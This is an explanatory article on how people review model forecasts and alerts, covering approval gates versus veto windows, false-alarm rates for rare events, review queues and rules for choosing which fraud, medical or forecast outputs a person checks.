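# Human review of model forecasts and alerts: how approval works and how to choose what to review

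## What happens between a model's output and the action it drives

Many organisations use statistical models to forecast demand, score payments for fraud or warn that a patient is getting worse, and have a person review the model's output before it leads to action. A planner may change a forecast before it becomes an order, an analyst may clear or confirm a fraud alert, and a nurse may read a chart before calling a doctor. Organisations usually do this because people can catch some of the model's errors and because some actions are hard to undo. In a few fields the law also requires it. The difficulty is mostly the volume of outputs. A model can score every payment a bank handles in a day, while the bank's analysts can look at only a few hundred. The number of outputs, or hours of work, that reviewers can handle in a given period is their review budget, and it is nearly always far too small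 to cover all the model's outputs.

### From score to recorded outcome

In card fraud detection, a model computes a score for each payment from the amount, the merchant, the time of day and the customer's history. The bank chooses a threshold, the score above which a payment becomes an alert. Other payments go through without review. Each alert waits in a queue until an analyst opens it. The analyst, who may have information that the model did not use, such as what the customer said on the phone, confirms the suspicion, clears the payment or passes the case to a colleague. A decision to change or reject what the model proposed is called an override. The bank then blocks or releases the payment, or freezes the card. It records the outcome and later uses these records to judge the model and train the next one.

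A forecast goes through much the same steps, except that the model outputs a quantity and the threshold may apply to something else, such as the value of the order the forecast would trigger.

Cases can get lost at each step. A fraudulent payment that scores just under the threshold never reaches a person, and one that scores above it may sit in the queue until the money is gone. The bank soon learns whether the payments its analysts investigated were fraudulent, but it learns about the rest only if a customer complains. This gap in the data, which statisticians call selective labels, makes a model look more or less accurate than it is.

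People filter out some of the cases that a threshold lets through, and they also act on cases below it. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* (Gonem, Lemberger and colleagues, 2024) examined a score that British hospitals use to spot deteriorating patients. The study found that in 101 of 687 urgent medical reviews, staff had called for help even though the patient's score was below the threshold.

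The records an organisation keeps of each review decision determine what it can learn later. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes logging the reviewer's action, the time, a reason code and any later correction, then sorting the results into four groups: machine errors the reviewer corrected, machine errors the reviewer accepted, correct outputs the reviewer changed for no good reason, and unclear cases that went to someone else. The proposal concerns software that reads invoices and bank statements, and Lonkar reports no measurements. But the four groups fit any of the settings above, and a log that records only "approved" or "rejected" lacks the information needed to sort cases into them.

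### Three arrangements, and what each does when nobody answers

A bank could hold a suspicious payment until an analyst releases it, send it after half an hour unless an analyst stops it, or let all such payments through and have analysts check a sample the following week.

Holding the payment is an approval gate, a step at which a person must approve, change or cancel the output before it leads to action. Until the analyst acts, no payment is made. This is safe only when inaction is safe, and often it isn't. During a power cut in San Francisco one Saturday in December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm the choice. A spike in these requests created a backlog, and some cars' delays added to congestion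 on streets that were already jammed. Waymo had adopted the confirmation step as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

The half-hour delay is a veto window, and its failure is much harder to see. Payments leave on time even if the analyst is late, and if the analyst is absent, the system becomes fully automatic. Unless the software logs which cases someone opened, the records don't show whether the analyst read a case and agreed or never saw it.

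When a reviewer checks payments after the system has acted on them, even a prompt review comes too late to prevent an error on an individual payment. The reviewer can still change how the next batch is handled by moving the threshold or having the model retrained. A delay in review means the same error repeats for longer.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) describe approval as a gate and the veto as a switch on a process that runs by default. They argue that the person's role differs in kind between the two, because under approval no output takes effect without the person, while under a veto every output takes effect by default. An older scale of automation levels lists them as levels five and six, as though the veto merely gave the machine a little more authority. Baum and Laux also point out that elapsed time is a poor guide, because staff who review a day's decisions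 in a batch before any takes effect can still stop each one.

The default when no reviewer responds therefore matters more than the step's name. If a timer releases the payment when it runs out, the step is a veto window, even if the policy document calls it approval. Lonkar recommends that timeouts "fail closed", so that the case goes to review or quarantine and never to automatic processing. The action then still requires approval, but the queue is longer.

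Organisations often start with approval and loosen it. In the interviews behind *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly everyone took human approval to be the current default, and many expected a move towards supervision with the power to intervene. Utah's trials of AI prescription renewals plan for this shift in stages. The Utah Office of AI Policy requires physicians to review the first 250 requests handled by Legion's system, which renews maintenance psychiatric medication, before the prescriptions reach the pharmacy, with agreement above 98%. Physicians then review the next 1,000 afterwards, with agreement above 99%, and later review monthly random samples. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's account of a renewal pilot in the state, puts the later random sample at about 10% of renewals. Pilots do not advance automatically. The Utah Office of AI Policy's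 *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* records that after about three months, another company's pilot, Doctronic's, was still in its first phase, with a practitioner authorising every request.

Lonkar calculates that if n independent checked cases contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 250 cases, that is 1.2%. To show that a serious error happens less than once in a thousand cases, an organisation needs about 2,995 error-free ones. A short run under approval can therefore expose a bad system, but it provides little evidence about rare and dangerous mistakes, which are often the reason for having a reviewer.

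### Why rare events produce mostly false alarms

Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments a day, of which 100 are fraudulent. Its model catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the 99,900 legitimate payments. It therefore raises 80 true alerts and 999 false ones a day, so 7.4% of its 1,079 alerts are correct.

The 80% is the model's sensitivity, the share of real cases it catches. The 7.4% is its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, which medical papers call positive predictive value. Turned upside down, precision gives the number needed to evaluate: an analyst must check between 13 and 14 alerts to find one fraud. If p is the share of payments that are fraudulent, s the sensitivity and f the share of legitimate payments the model flags, then

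precision = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p)).

When p is tiny, even a small f produces far more false alerts than true ones, because legitimate payments vastly outnumber frauds, here by almost a thousand to one. Catching every fraud would raise this model's precision only to 9.1%. Raising precision to one half at the present sensitivity would require cutting false flags from 1% of legitimate payments to 0.08%. Precision is this low because fraud is rare, and the same model would have a precision of about 90% if one payment in ten were fraudulent. A vendor's accuracy figures from a test set rich in fraud may therefore be a very poor guide to what analysts will see.

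Real payment fraud is rarer than in the example. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, puts fraud in the European Economic Area at about 0.015% of card payments by number, and at 0.002% to 0.003% of credit transfers. At the card rate, 100,000 payments would include about 15 frauds, and the model above would raise 12 true alerts and 1,000 false ones, a precision of 1.2%. For credit transfers, precision would be roughly 0.2%.

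Ten analysts who each check 40 alerts a day can review 400 of the 1,079. If they take alerts in no particular order and recognise every fraud they open, they find about 30 of the day's 100 frauds. The model missed 20, and the other 50 are among the 679 alerts that nobody opened. A better order would raise the 30 (the next section covers rules for ranking outputs), but the team would still leave 679 alerts unopened.

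### How queues behave near full load

A team that receives almost three times what it can handle will clearly fall behind, but waits become long well before that, while reviewers still have some time to spare.

The simplest model of a queue, which queueing theorists write as M/M/1, has one reviewer who takes cases in order of arrival. Cases arrive at random and independently of one another, at an average of λ an hour. Handling times also vary at random, with many short cases and a few long ones (an exponential distribution), and the reviewer can handle μ an hour on average. As long as λ is smaller than μ, the average time from a case's arrival to its decision is 1/(μ − λ) hours. For a reviewer who handles 10 cases an hour:

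| Arrivals per hour | Share of time busy | Average time from arrival to decision | Average number of open cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 hours | 99 |

When arrivals rise from 8 to 9.5 an hour, the workload grows by less than a fifth but the delay quadruples. Handling a case still takes six minutes, and the rest of the delay is waiting. Reviewers can't save idle time from a quiet period for later, so they need spare capacity to clear the backlog from a busy one. At 9.5 arrivals an hour, or 95% load, that spare capacity is half a case an hour. At 10 or more arrivals an hour, the queue keeps growing.

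These are long-run averages, and they depend on the assumptions. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a more general formula, in which the average wait before handling is ρ/(1 − ρ) × the average handling time × (1 + c²)/2, where ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy and c² measures how widely handling times vary. In the M/M/1 model, c² is 1. If every case took exactly six minutes, c² would be 0 and the waits would halve. A few cases that take hours would lengthen them. In one example from the paper, AI drafts cut the average human time per task from 1 hour to 0.85, but errors that slip past review come back as long repairs, which raises c² from 0.10 to 1.25. When fewer than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, the average wait is then longer with AI drafts than without them. The parameters were chosen, not observed in a workplace, but the example shows why average time per case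 is not enough to plan a team.

The assumption that requests arrive randomly and independently is also optimistic. Waymo's requests came together because one power cut caused them all, and a fraud ring or a flu season causes similar surges in other queues.

Items wait less at the same load when several reviewers share one queue, but the team must still review them faster than they arrive. At the payments company Block, alerts outpaced reviews for years. Its Cash App service lets people send money to each other, and software raises alerts on transactions that may involve money laundering. The NYDFS's *Consent Order* (2025), an enforcement order from the New York State Department of Financial Services, reports that the backlog grew from about 18,000 alerts in 2018 to more than 169,000 by 2020. Block had failed to predict how customer growth would affect alert volumes and staffing, and new monitoring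 tools had added more alerts. Its procedures gave analysts 60 days to review an alert, but in the regulator's later sample, from February 2021 to September 2022, investigations began an average of 70 days after the alert, and reports to the authorities followed after 129. Potentially illicit activity continued in the meantime. Block paid a $40 million penalty, which also covered other failings.

### What a manager can change

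A manager with too many alerts can adjust the threshold, the number of staff, the time spent on each case, how repeat alerts are merged, and the rules that close alerts automatically.

Raising the threshold can catch more fraud when analysts cannot check every alert, even though the model itself detects less. Suppose a higher threshold in the payment example cuts sensitivity from 80% to 60% and false flags from 1% to 0.3%. The model now raises 360 alerts, 60 of them true. Ten analysts can check them all, so they find 60 frauds a day instead of about 30, because most alerts at the old setting went unread. Software can make this adjustment continuously. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes a system that sends a case to a person whenever it cannot narrow the answer to a single label, and that tolerates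 a higher error rate when too few reviewers are available. This keeps the queue stable but makes the machine's decisions less reliable at the busiest times, a trade-off that someone should approve beforehand.

Adding staff is the simplest remedy and usually the most expensive. At the original threshold, the bank would need 27 analysts just to keep up, and they would be busy 99.9% of the time. With 32, they would be busy about 84% of the time.

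Cutting the time per case is the tempting lever. If the reviewer in the table takes five minutes instead of six, at 9.5 arrivals an hour, the average delay drops from two hours to 24 minutes. But the queue figures don't show what the reviewer would have caught with the extra minute. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) guards against rushed reviews with a fixed cap on review hours, for example 100 a week. Work that exceeds the cap carries over, so the next backlog equals the old backlog plus new work minus the cap, and never falls below zero. The cap keeps reviewers from skimming, but it does not reduce the work, so a manager who adopts it still has to use one of the other levers.

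Merging related alerts has fewer drawbacks. Six payments on a stolen card may set off six alerts about one theft, and an analyst can settle them together. The danger is that a merging rule files a new alert under a closed case. Automatic closing goes further by dismissing alerts without review, such as those on payments to a landlord the customer has paid for years. The bank therefore needs to check a random sample of the closed alerts, or it won't find out when the rule goes wrong.

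### Approving too much and dismissing too much

So far we have assumed that the reviewer has time to judge each case on its merits and does so. But reviewers also tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which is called automation bias, and to ignore alerts after many false ones, which is called alert fatigue.

Automation bias and alert fatigue push reviewers in opposite directions because reviewers learn from what the model usually gets right or wrong. Someone who reviews proposals from a model that is right 98 times in 100 finds that checking almost never changes anything, and drifts into approving them without checking. The fraud analyst in the example starts to see suspicious payments as false alarms, because dismissing every alert unread would be correct 93 times in 100. The same analyst can do both in one morning, trusting the model when it rates a payment safe and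 dismissing its alerts. In Lonkar's four groups, automation bias increases the number of machine errors that reviewers accept, and alert fatigue increases the number of correct outputs that they overturn.

Approval figures alone are not enough to detect either habit. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that where approval is a formality, the system is in practice more autonomous than the policy describes, and suggests measuring how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject. But a low rejection rate is ambiguous, because a very good model would also produce one. The paper also describes a more informative test for habituation, which adds harmless but materially wrong proposals to the queue, blocks them from taking effect, and counts how many the reviewers catch. The same method should work for alert fatigue, using planted alerts that deserve action.

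Light checking can be a sensible response to a heavy workload rather than a bias. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer with a full queue does best by checking less, because every minute spent on one case delays all the others. The reviewer examines an output only if its chance of being wrong exceeds a cut-off, which equals the value of the reviewer's time divided by the product of the loss from a missed error and the effectiveness of checking. In one worked example, risky drafts become more common, the queue fills, and the cut-off rises from about 11% to 33%, so the reviewer approves more doubtful drafts without examining them. When workload is the cause, reminding reviewers to be vigilant will do little, and the manager has to reduce the number of incoming cases or add review capacity.

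## How to choose which outputs a person should review

Ten analysts can check 400 of the 1,079 fraud alerts in the earlier example, so the bank needs a rule for choosing the 400. Five rules are in use: review the highest scores; review the cases the model is least sure of; let the system act alone on the highest and lowest scores and review those in between; review the cases where a check prevents the greatest expected loss; and add a random sample to find errors that the other rules miss. Two of these rules can select entirely different cases from the same day's payments, because they rest on different assumptions about the cost of errors, the skill of the reviewers and what happens to unchecked payments.

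### Highest scores first

Reviewing alerts in order of score, highest first, requires no information beyond the score, which is probably a large part of the rule's appeal. The rule works well when nothing happens to a payment unless an analyst acts and when every fraud costs about the same. The expected loss that each check prevents is then roughly proportional to the score. In the bank's case, a perfect ranking would put all 80 true alerts among the 400 that the analysts open, whereas a random order would put about 30 there.

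Ranking payments by their probability of fraud works poorly when losses vary. It puts a 20-euro payment with a 90% chance of fraud ahead of a 5,000-euro payment with a 60% chance, although the expected losses are 18 euros and 3,000 euros. It also wastes checks if the bank can block payments automatically, because an analyst who opens a payment that is 95% likely to be fraudulent will usually just confirm the model's output.

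A high score also doesn't mean that a reviewer can correct the error. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) used public data to build 720 answers of the kind an AI assistant might give about company accounts and scientific claims, half of them wrong in known ways. They compared two ways of choosing 20% of the answers for review. One ranked answers by the estimated chance of being wrong. The other multiplied that chance by how easily someone could correct the error from the available evidence and by how much the error mattered. (The full score also divides by the cost of a check, but this was the same for every answer in the main test.) Both methods selected almost nothing but wrong answers. By the benchmark's rules, only about 43 of the errors selected on risk alone were repairable, compared with 102 of those selected with the combined score. The combined score stayed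 ahead when the share reviewed varied from 5% to 40%.

Despite the improvement, answers that overstated the scope of the evidence were hard to fix, so none of them were reviewed at the 20% budget, and the total severity of the unreviewed errors was higher. The test also involved no people. Park and colleagues, who work at the company Tynapse, assigned fixability and impact by type of error, and real reviewers might find different errors easy to fix.

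### Least certain first

On a yes-or-no question, a model's prediction is least certain at a probability of 50%. With more than two possible answers, a common measure of uncertainty is 1 minus the model's probability for the most likely answer. *PairAudit* (2026), a method for guiding reviewers when the data have changed since training, uses a baseline in which reviewers start with the least certain prediction and stop when the budget runs out. The method aims to correct more errors with the same budget by changing which cases are reviewed.

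The least-certain rule makes sense if the model makes more errors when its certainty is low, if a missed case does as much harm as a false alarm, and if people do better than the model on the cases that are hard for it. A blurred scan, for instance, may be too unclear for either the radiologist or the model to read correctly, and then the check takes time and changes little.

Confident errors are a more serious problem, because the rule ranks them last for review. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, had three small open language models answer numerical questions about company filings and then answer each question eight more times. On the larger of two question sets, 15% to 23% of the answers that all eight repeats agreed with were wrong. Wang also ranked answers for review by the model's own true-or-false judgement of its answer, alone or combined with the probabilities it had given to its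 words. Reviewing the first 20% of answers in these rankings caught between 7% and 25% of the confident errors, while a random choice would catch 20%. For one of the three models, reviewing the least certain answers was therefore much worse than chance at finding the errors a reader is most likely to miss.

Probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, caught 26% to 40% of the confident errors at the same budget. But they require access to those activations, and a probe trained on one set of questions did not work well on the other.

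### What a check is worth

The value of having a person review an output is the expected loss the review prevents, minus the cost of the review. For a yes-or-no case, this value can be derived in a few lines.

Take a payment that is fraudulent with probability p. Letting a fraud through loses L, and blocking a legitimate payment costs c, mostly in lost business and an annoyed customer. If nobody checks, the bank can let the payment through, with an expected loss of pL, or block it, with an expected loss of (1 − p)c. A sensible automatic rule takes the cheaper action, so the expected loss without review is

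min(pL, (1 − p)c).

Now suppose the payment goes to an analyst whose verdict settles the matter. The analyst has a sensitivity of s and a specificity of t. Specificity is the share of legitimate payments that the analyst correctly clears. With probability p(1 − s), the payment is fraudulent and the analyst misses it, which loses L. With probability (1 − p)(1 − t), it is legitimate and the analyst blocks it, which costs c. The check itself costs r. Therefore

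value of review = min(pL, (1 − p)c) − [p(1 − s)L + (1 − p)(1 − t)c] − r.

Suppose that a false alarm costs 50 euros, a check costs 5, and analysts are right about 90% of frauds and 90% of legitimate payments, so c = 50, r = 5 and s = t = 0.9. Three alerts arrive (amounts in euros):

| Alert | Chance of fraud (p) | Loss if missed (L) | Expected loss without review | Expected loss after review | Value of review |
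|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 1,000 | 2.50 (block) | 95.25 | −97.75 |
| B | 10% | 400 | 40.00 (let through) | 8.50 | 26.50 |
| C | 50% | 60 | 25.00 (block) | 5.50 | 14.50 |

An analyst with time for one check would open A under the highest-score rule and C under the least-certain rule, but checking B is worth the most. B has a low score, and the model gives it a fairly high probability of being legitimate. The check is valuable because a fraud would be expensive and the two automatic actions are almost equally bad, at 40 and 45 euros, so a verdict from someone who is usually right can easily change the decision.

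Reviewing A increases the expected loss. The automatic block has an expected cost of only 2.50 euros, which is the 5% chance that the payment is legitimate multiplied by the cost of wrongly stopping it. If an analyst decides instead, there is a 9.5% chance of releasing a fraudulent payment and losing 1,000 euros. Even a perfect analyst would cost 5 euros to save 2.50. If checks were free, an analyst with the same specificity would still have to catch more than 99.7% of frauds to do better than the automatic block.

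Most of that harm comes from making the verdict final. If the analyst clears A, Bayes' rule lowers the chance of fraud from 95% to 68%. Blocking is still far cheaper, with an expected loss of 16 euros against 679 for release. A bank that treated the verdict as one more piece of evidence would block A whatever the analyst concluded, and would waste only the 5 euros spent on the check. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about forecasts. If a system must use an expert's answer unchanged, a forecaster whose estimates are consistently too high may not seem worth consulting, even though subtracting the usual error would make the estimates useful. The paper's system learns such corrections from past answers. On four streams of test data, its total cost, including the experts' fees, was lower than that of seven methods that used the answers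 unchanged.

The ranking in this example also depends on what the bank does when nobody checks. If the system cannot block anything without a person, the expected loss without review is pL, however high the score. Checking A is then worth 950 − 95.25 − 5 = 849.75 euros, which puts A back at the top of the list. Reviewing the highest scores is therefore reasonable when alerts have no effect until somebody reads them, but it is a poor rule if the system can act on its own predictions.

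Lonkar derives a simpler rule for software that reads invoices, where the alternative to review is always to accept the output. Review is worthwhile only if the chance that a field is correct is below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the chance that an error remains after review, c is the cost of a check, and L is the loss from an error. Suppose a check costs 5 euros and leaves a 2% chance of error. A field where an error would cost 100 euros is then worth reviewing if it is less than 93% likely to be correct. If an error would cost only 5 euros, review is never worthwhile. A single confidence threshold therefore doesn't suit every field on an invoice or every type of document.

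When review time is short, the bank should check alerts roughly in order of value per minute of checking, and stop early if checking more would add no value. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, prove that the best rule also counts the delay to other cases in the queue against each check, so the threshold for sending a case to a person changes with the backlog. In their simulations with medical exam questions, a rule that accounted for the queue had no advantage when the expert answered each question before the next arrived, but it did much better when questions piled up. Their model assumes that experts are always right, so it leaves out cases like A.

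### A band between two thresholds

With two thresholds, the system dismisses everything below the lower one, acts on everything above the upper one and sends the rest to people. The formula for the value of review shows where they belong. A check is worth its cost when p lies between

(r + (1 − t)c) / (sL + (1 − t)c) and (tc − r) / (tc + (1 − s)L).

At the costs used above, the band runs from 17% to 78% when the possible loss on a payment is 60 euros, from 3% to 47% when it is 400, and from 1% to 28% when it is 1,000. Because the band moves down as the possible loss grows, a bank that uses one pair of thresholds for all payments will check large payments that it should block, and won't check others that look only slightly suspicious but that it should check.

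Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, show how to set the two thresholds for a given review budget. They assume accurate probabilities and reviewers who never make mistakes. If the aim is to get as many cases right as possible, the benefit of checking a case with predicted probability p is min(p, 1 − p). This is largest at 50%, so the best band is centred there. The band moves if the aim is a high F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity.

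Muric and Minton simulated 10,000 cases with scores bunched near 0 and 1, and tried 900 pairs of thresholds. With 20% of cases under review, the best F1 score was about 0.93, and each further check raised it by less. They also applied the method to their company's record-matching software, where F1 rose above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs under review. But they had no true labels for those pairs and calculated F1 from the model's own probabilities. The result therefore assumes that those probabilities are right, which the test didn't check.

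How much review looks worthwhile depends heavily on whether reviewers are assumed to be perfect. If they are, widening the band never increases errors. If they get 10% of cases wrong, the benefit of a free check falls to min(p, 1 − p) − 0.1, and reviewing cases with p below 10% or above 90% adds more errors than it removes. Muric and Minton leave imperfect reviewers to future work. Retailers face the same question when they decide what share of their products planners should review, as do breast screening programmes that send only some scans to a second reader.

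### Deferral learned from data

Since the 1950s, researchers have studied systems that can decline to decide. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) cites two papers by Chow, from 1957 and 1970, on rejection by confidence. Chow's reject option lets a classifier pass on a case for a fixed penalty. If the penalty is 1 for an error and d for a rejection, the classifier should reject whenever its most likely answer has a probability below 1 − d. With d = 0.1, it decides alone only when that probability is at least 90%. This is the same as reviewing every case with a positive value of review, if both kinds of error have a penalty of 1 and the reviewer is always right. Recent work still refers to Chow's rule. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) proves that one of its deferral rules is equivalent to it.

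Chow's rule depends only on the model's confidence, not on who reviews the case. Suppose a model is 70% sure about some payments to new landlords and some to foreign shops. Analysts can settle the landlord payments with a phone call, but they do no better than the model on the shop payments. Chow's rule treats both kinds alike, although only the landlord payments are worth an analyst's time.

Learning to defer addresses this by training the deferral rule on people's past decisions. For each past case, the algorithm needs the model's input, the person's decision and the true outcome. It counts the model's error if the system keeps the case, or the person's error plus a penalty for consulting them if the system passes the case on. It then searches for the rule with the lowest total. Because a count of errors changes in jumps and is hard to minimise, the algorithm minimises a smoother substitute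 called a surrogate loss. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri with first training a predictor and a deferral rule together, in 2016, and Madras and colleagues with including human decisions in the total being minimised. Later researchers looked for surrogates that lead to the right rule given enough data, and extended the method to several experts and to limits on each analyst's workload.

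The method needs records of both human decisions and true outcomes for the same cases, which few organisations have. Those that do usually have them only for cases that somebody chose to review. A rule learned from last year's analysts may also work poorly for this year's team.

### Tests at fixed review budgets

*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) compares several selection rules on the same chest X-rays. The authors' own score is close to the value of review, but it leaves out the cost of the check and treats the radiologist's opinion as evidence, not as a final verdict. For each X-ray, it estimates what the radiologist is likely to conclude, how much that would change the probability of disease, and how much better the resulting decision would be. If no likely opinion would change the decision, the score is zero, however much the radiologist knows.

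Five radiologists had read 500 X-rays for five conditions, giving 25 reader-condition pairs. A standard image classifier supplied the model's probabilities, and the majority vote of the other four readers was treated as the truth. Each rule chose 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the cases for review, using only what was known beforehand. The researchers repeated the comparison with three sets of rewards for correct decisions: equal for sick and healthy patients, five times as large for sick patients, and five times as large for healthy ones. The table gives the average gain per case over no review. With equal rewards, a gain of 0.1 means ten more correct decisions per 100 cases.

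| How the rule chose cases | Equal stakes, 5% reviewed | 10% | 20% | 50% | Sick patients count five times, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision value | 0.046 | 0.088 | 0.164 | 0.333 | 0.191 |
| Closeness to the decision threshold | 0.040 | 0.074 | 0.144 | 0.280 | 0.189 |
| Model uncertainty | 0.040 | 0.074 | 0.144 | 0.280 | 0.149 |
| Information the reader adds | 0.021 | 0.046 | 0.092 | 0.254 | 0.129 |
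| Learned deferral | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.070 | 0.249 | 0.188 |
| Random choice | 0.018 | 0.039 | 0.076 | 0.202 | 0.109 |

With equal stakes, decision value did best at every budget, and model uncertainty was a respectable second. When sick patients counted five times as much, the probability above which treatment is the better choice fell from 50% to about 17%. Choosing cases by model uncertainty then gave reviewers the wrong ones. Choosing the cases closest to the new threshold did almost as well as decision value, and slightly better at the 50% budget. A hospital that knows how harmful each kind of error is but has no model of its readers could therefore get most of the benefit from this simpler rule.

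When healthy patients counted five times as much, no rule gained more than about 0.003 per case. A reader's opinion could hardly ever change the decision, even where reader and model disagreed. Of the tenth of cases with the strongest disagreement, an average of 97.4% had an estimated review value of zero. Strong disagreement was therefore almost useless here for choosing which cases a person should review.

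When stakes were equal, learned deferral did worse than random choice at the three smaller budgets. This is probably due more to the version tested than to learned deferral itself, because each rule had only 280 training cases, and replacing the classifier with a small decision tree raised its gain at the 20% budget from 0.070 to 0.152.

The gains in the table are also larger than most organisations should expect. Reviewing a random half of the cases added 20 correct decisions per 100 cases, so the classifier alone must have been wrong on at least about 40% of them. A more accurate model would leave fewer errors for readers to correct. The readers' opinions came from an existing study, so the test does not show how readers would behave if they saw the model's output or had a long queue of cases to review.

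Ranking cases with the wrong weights can undo much of the benefit of review. Shah and colleagues ranked cases as if sick and healthy patients counted equally, then measured the results with sick patients counting five times as much. At review budgets up to 20%, the selected cases didn't overlap at all with those chosen using the correct weights. At the 20% budget, the mistake removed about a third of the gain from review.

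### When the order is enough

A model is calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the cases to which it gives a 20% probability turn out to be real. Good calibration takes work, but *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) shows that an organisation with a fixed review budget doesn't always need it. If the organisation checks a set number of cases with the lowest confidence scores, and every check costs the same, only the order of the scores matters. Doubling or squaring every score would send the same cases to review.

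A bank that ranks payments by score alone needs only the order of the scores to be right, but one that ranks by value of review multiplies the scores by losses and so needs calibrated probabilities. Suppose two payments will go through unless someone reviews them, one with a 20% chance of fraud and 1,000 euros at stake, the other with a 60% chance and 300 euros. The expected losses are 200 and 180 euros, so the larger payment comes first. If the model outputs the squares of these probabilities, 4% and 36%, the order of the scores is unchanged, but the products are now 40 and 108, and the smaller payment comes first. Shah and colleagues found a similar weakness in simulations. When they distorted the model's probabilities by multiplying the odds by about 2.7, their score assigned a positive value to roughly half of the cases in which review was worth nothing.

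Gulati and Wunder also warn against choosing a confidence score by its AUROC, a popular measure of ranking quality. Here, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. They prove that, for a given error rate, AUROC depends only on the share of errors caught, averaged over all review budgets from 0% to 100%. Performance at an 80% budget therefore counts as much as performance at 5%, even if the organisation will never review more than 5% of cases.

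Their experiments compared a probe with the model's own verdict on its answers, using three open language models and two sets of maths problems. In one of the six combinations, the probe had a slightly lower AUROC than the verdict, 0.858 against 0.873, but caught 40% of the errors at a 5% budget, compared with 31% for the verdict. Across all six, the probe caught between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points more errors at that budget. The advantage mostly disappeared when they trained the probe on one set of problems and used it on the other, with different model settings. In five of those six tests, the model's own verdict ranked answers better. An organisation should therefore compare scores on its own cases and at its own budget.

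### A random sample for what the other rules miss

Ranking rules share the model's blind spots because they all use its output. If the model gives a new kind of fraud a score of 1%, those payments will rank near the bottom of most lists. Nobody reviews them, so they don't get the labels that would reveal the mistake, which is the selective labels problem.

Saketos and colleagues describe the same problem, in which a system that overestimates its accuracy on one class of answers stops sending them to experts and so loses the feedback that would correct the estimate. Their algorithm guards against this by assuming the worst plausible accuracy for any class with few checked answers, which leads to more review early on. But it assumes that accuracy stays constant over time, which can fail in fraud detection because fraudsters change their methods. Continuing to review a random sample of all outputs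 doesn't depend on that assumption.

Random checks of payments without an alert find few frauds. In the running example, the 98,921 payments without an alert include 20 frauds. Analysts who spend 40 of their 400 daily checks on a random sample of these payments will find one fraud about every four months. The same 40 checks on automatically blocked payments like A, of which 5% are legitimate, would find two mistakes a day. Random sampling therefore measures false alarms among automatic blocks quickly but missed frauds very slowly. The bank can measure missed frauds faster by sampling more heavily where they are more likely or more expensive, for example just below the threshold or among large payments. It must then record each payment's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly, so that a sampled payment with a one-in-100 chance counts as 100 payments. Every payment needs some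 chance of selection, because the sample cannot reveal frauds among payments that are never selected.

Organisations with several models or kinds of alert must also decide how to divide the checks between them. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) proposes a method that uses the human labels collected so far to learn which tasks need more. The method matched the accuracy of an even split with up to 22.7% fewer labels in one comparison and up to 4.5% fewer in another.

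*When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) recommends full human review of a random fraction of cases, and its results show why this is needed even with a good selection rule. The study covered 3,408 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. A language model scored ten aspects of each paper, such as originality and clarity, and the researchers asked which of them a person should also judge. Human judgements on three well-chosen aspects predicted a paper's average review score about as well as judgements on all ten, though this result is probably optimistic because the researchers used a language model to extract the judgements from old reviews. But the rule never chose ethics at the budgets they studied. Only 1.6% to 3.8% of reviews discussed ethics, and a rule based on variation in human judgement cannot detect something so rare.

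Tan and colleagues therefore suggest that organisations decide in advance which issues a person will always judge, regardless of what the rule selects. In their data, always having a person judge ethics added one question per paper and barely changed the accuracy of the predictions. A bank could do the same for rare actions with serious consequences, such as freezing a customer's only account.

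## Demand forecasts: when planners should override the system

A demand planner can change a forecast of 500 units to 520 or to 900, whereas a fraud analyst either blocks a payment or releases it. The result of a planner's review therefore depends on how far the planner changes forecasts as well as on which ones the planner chooses to review. Companies also learn more about their planners than banks learn about their analysts, because sales figures arrive for nearly every product, whether or not anyone reviewed its forecast. The main gap is that these figures leave out what a shop would have sold if it hadn't run out of stock.

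### From forecast to order

A forecasting system predicts sales of each product for the next week or month, often shop by shop. Many systems use exponential smoothing, a weighted average of past sales in which recent periods count most. Planners review some of the forecasts and change those they disagree with, perhaps because a promotion is coming or a large customer has cancelled. Ordering software then takes the final forecast, adds a reserve against unexpectedly high demand, subtracts the stock already on hand or on its way, and orders the rest. The software usually uses the system's forecast if nobody changes it, so for most products planners can step in before the order is placed but don't have to approve the forecast.

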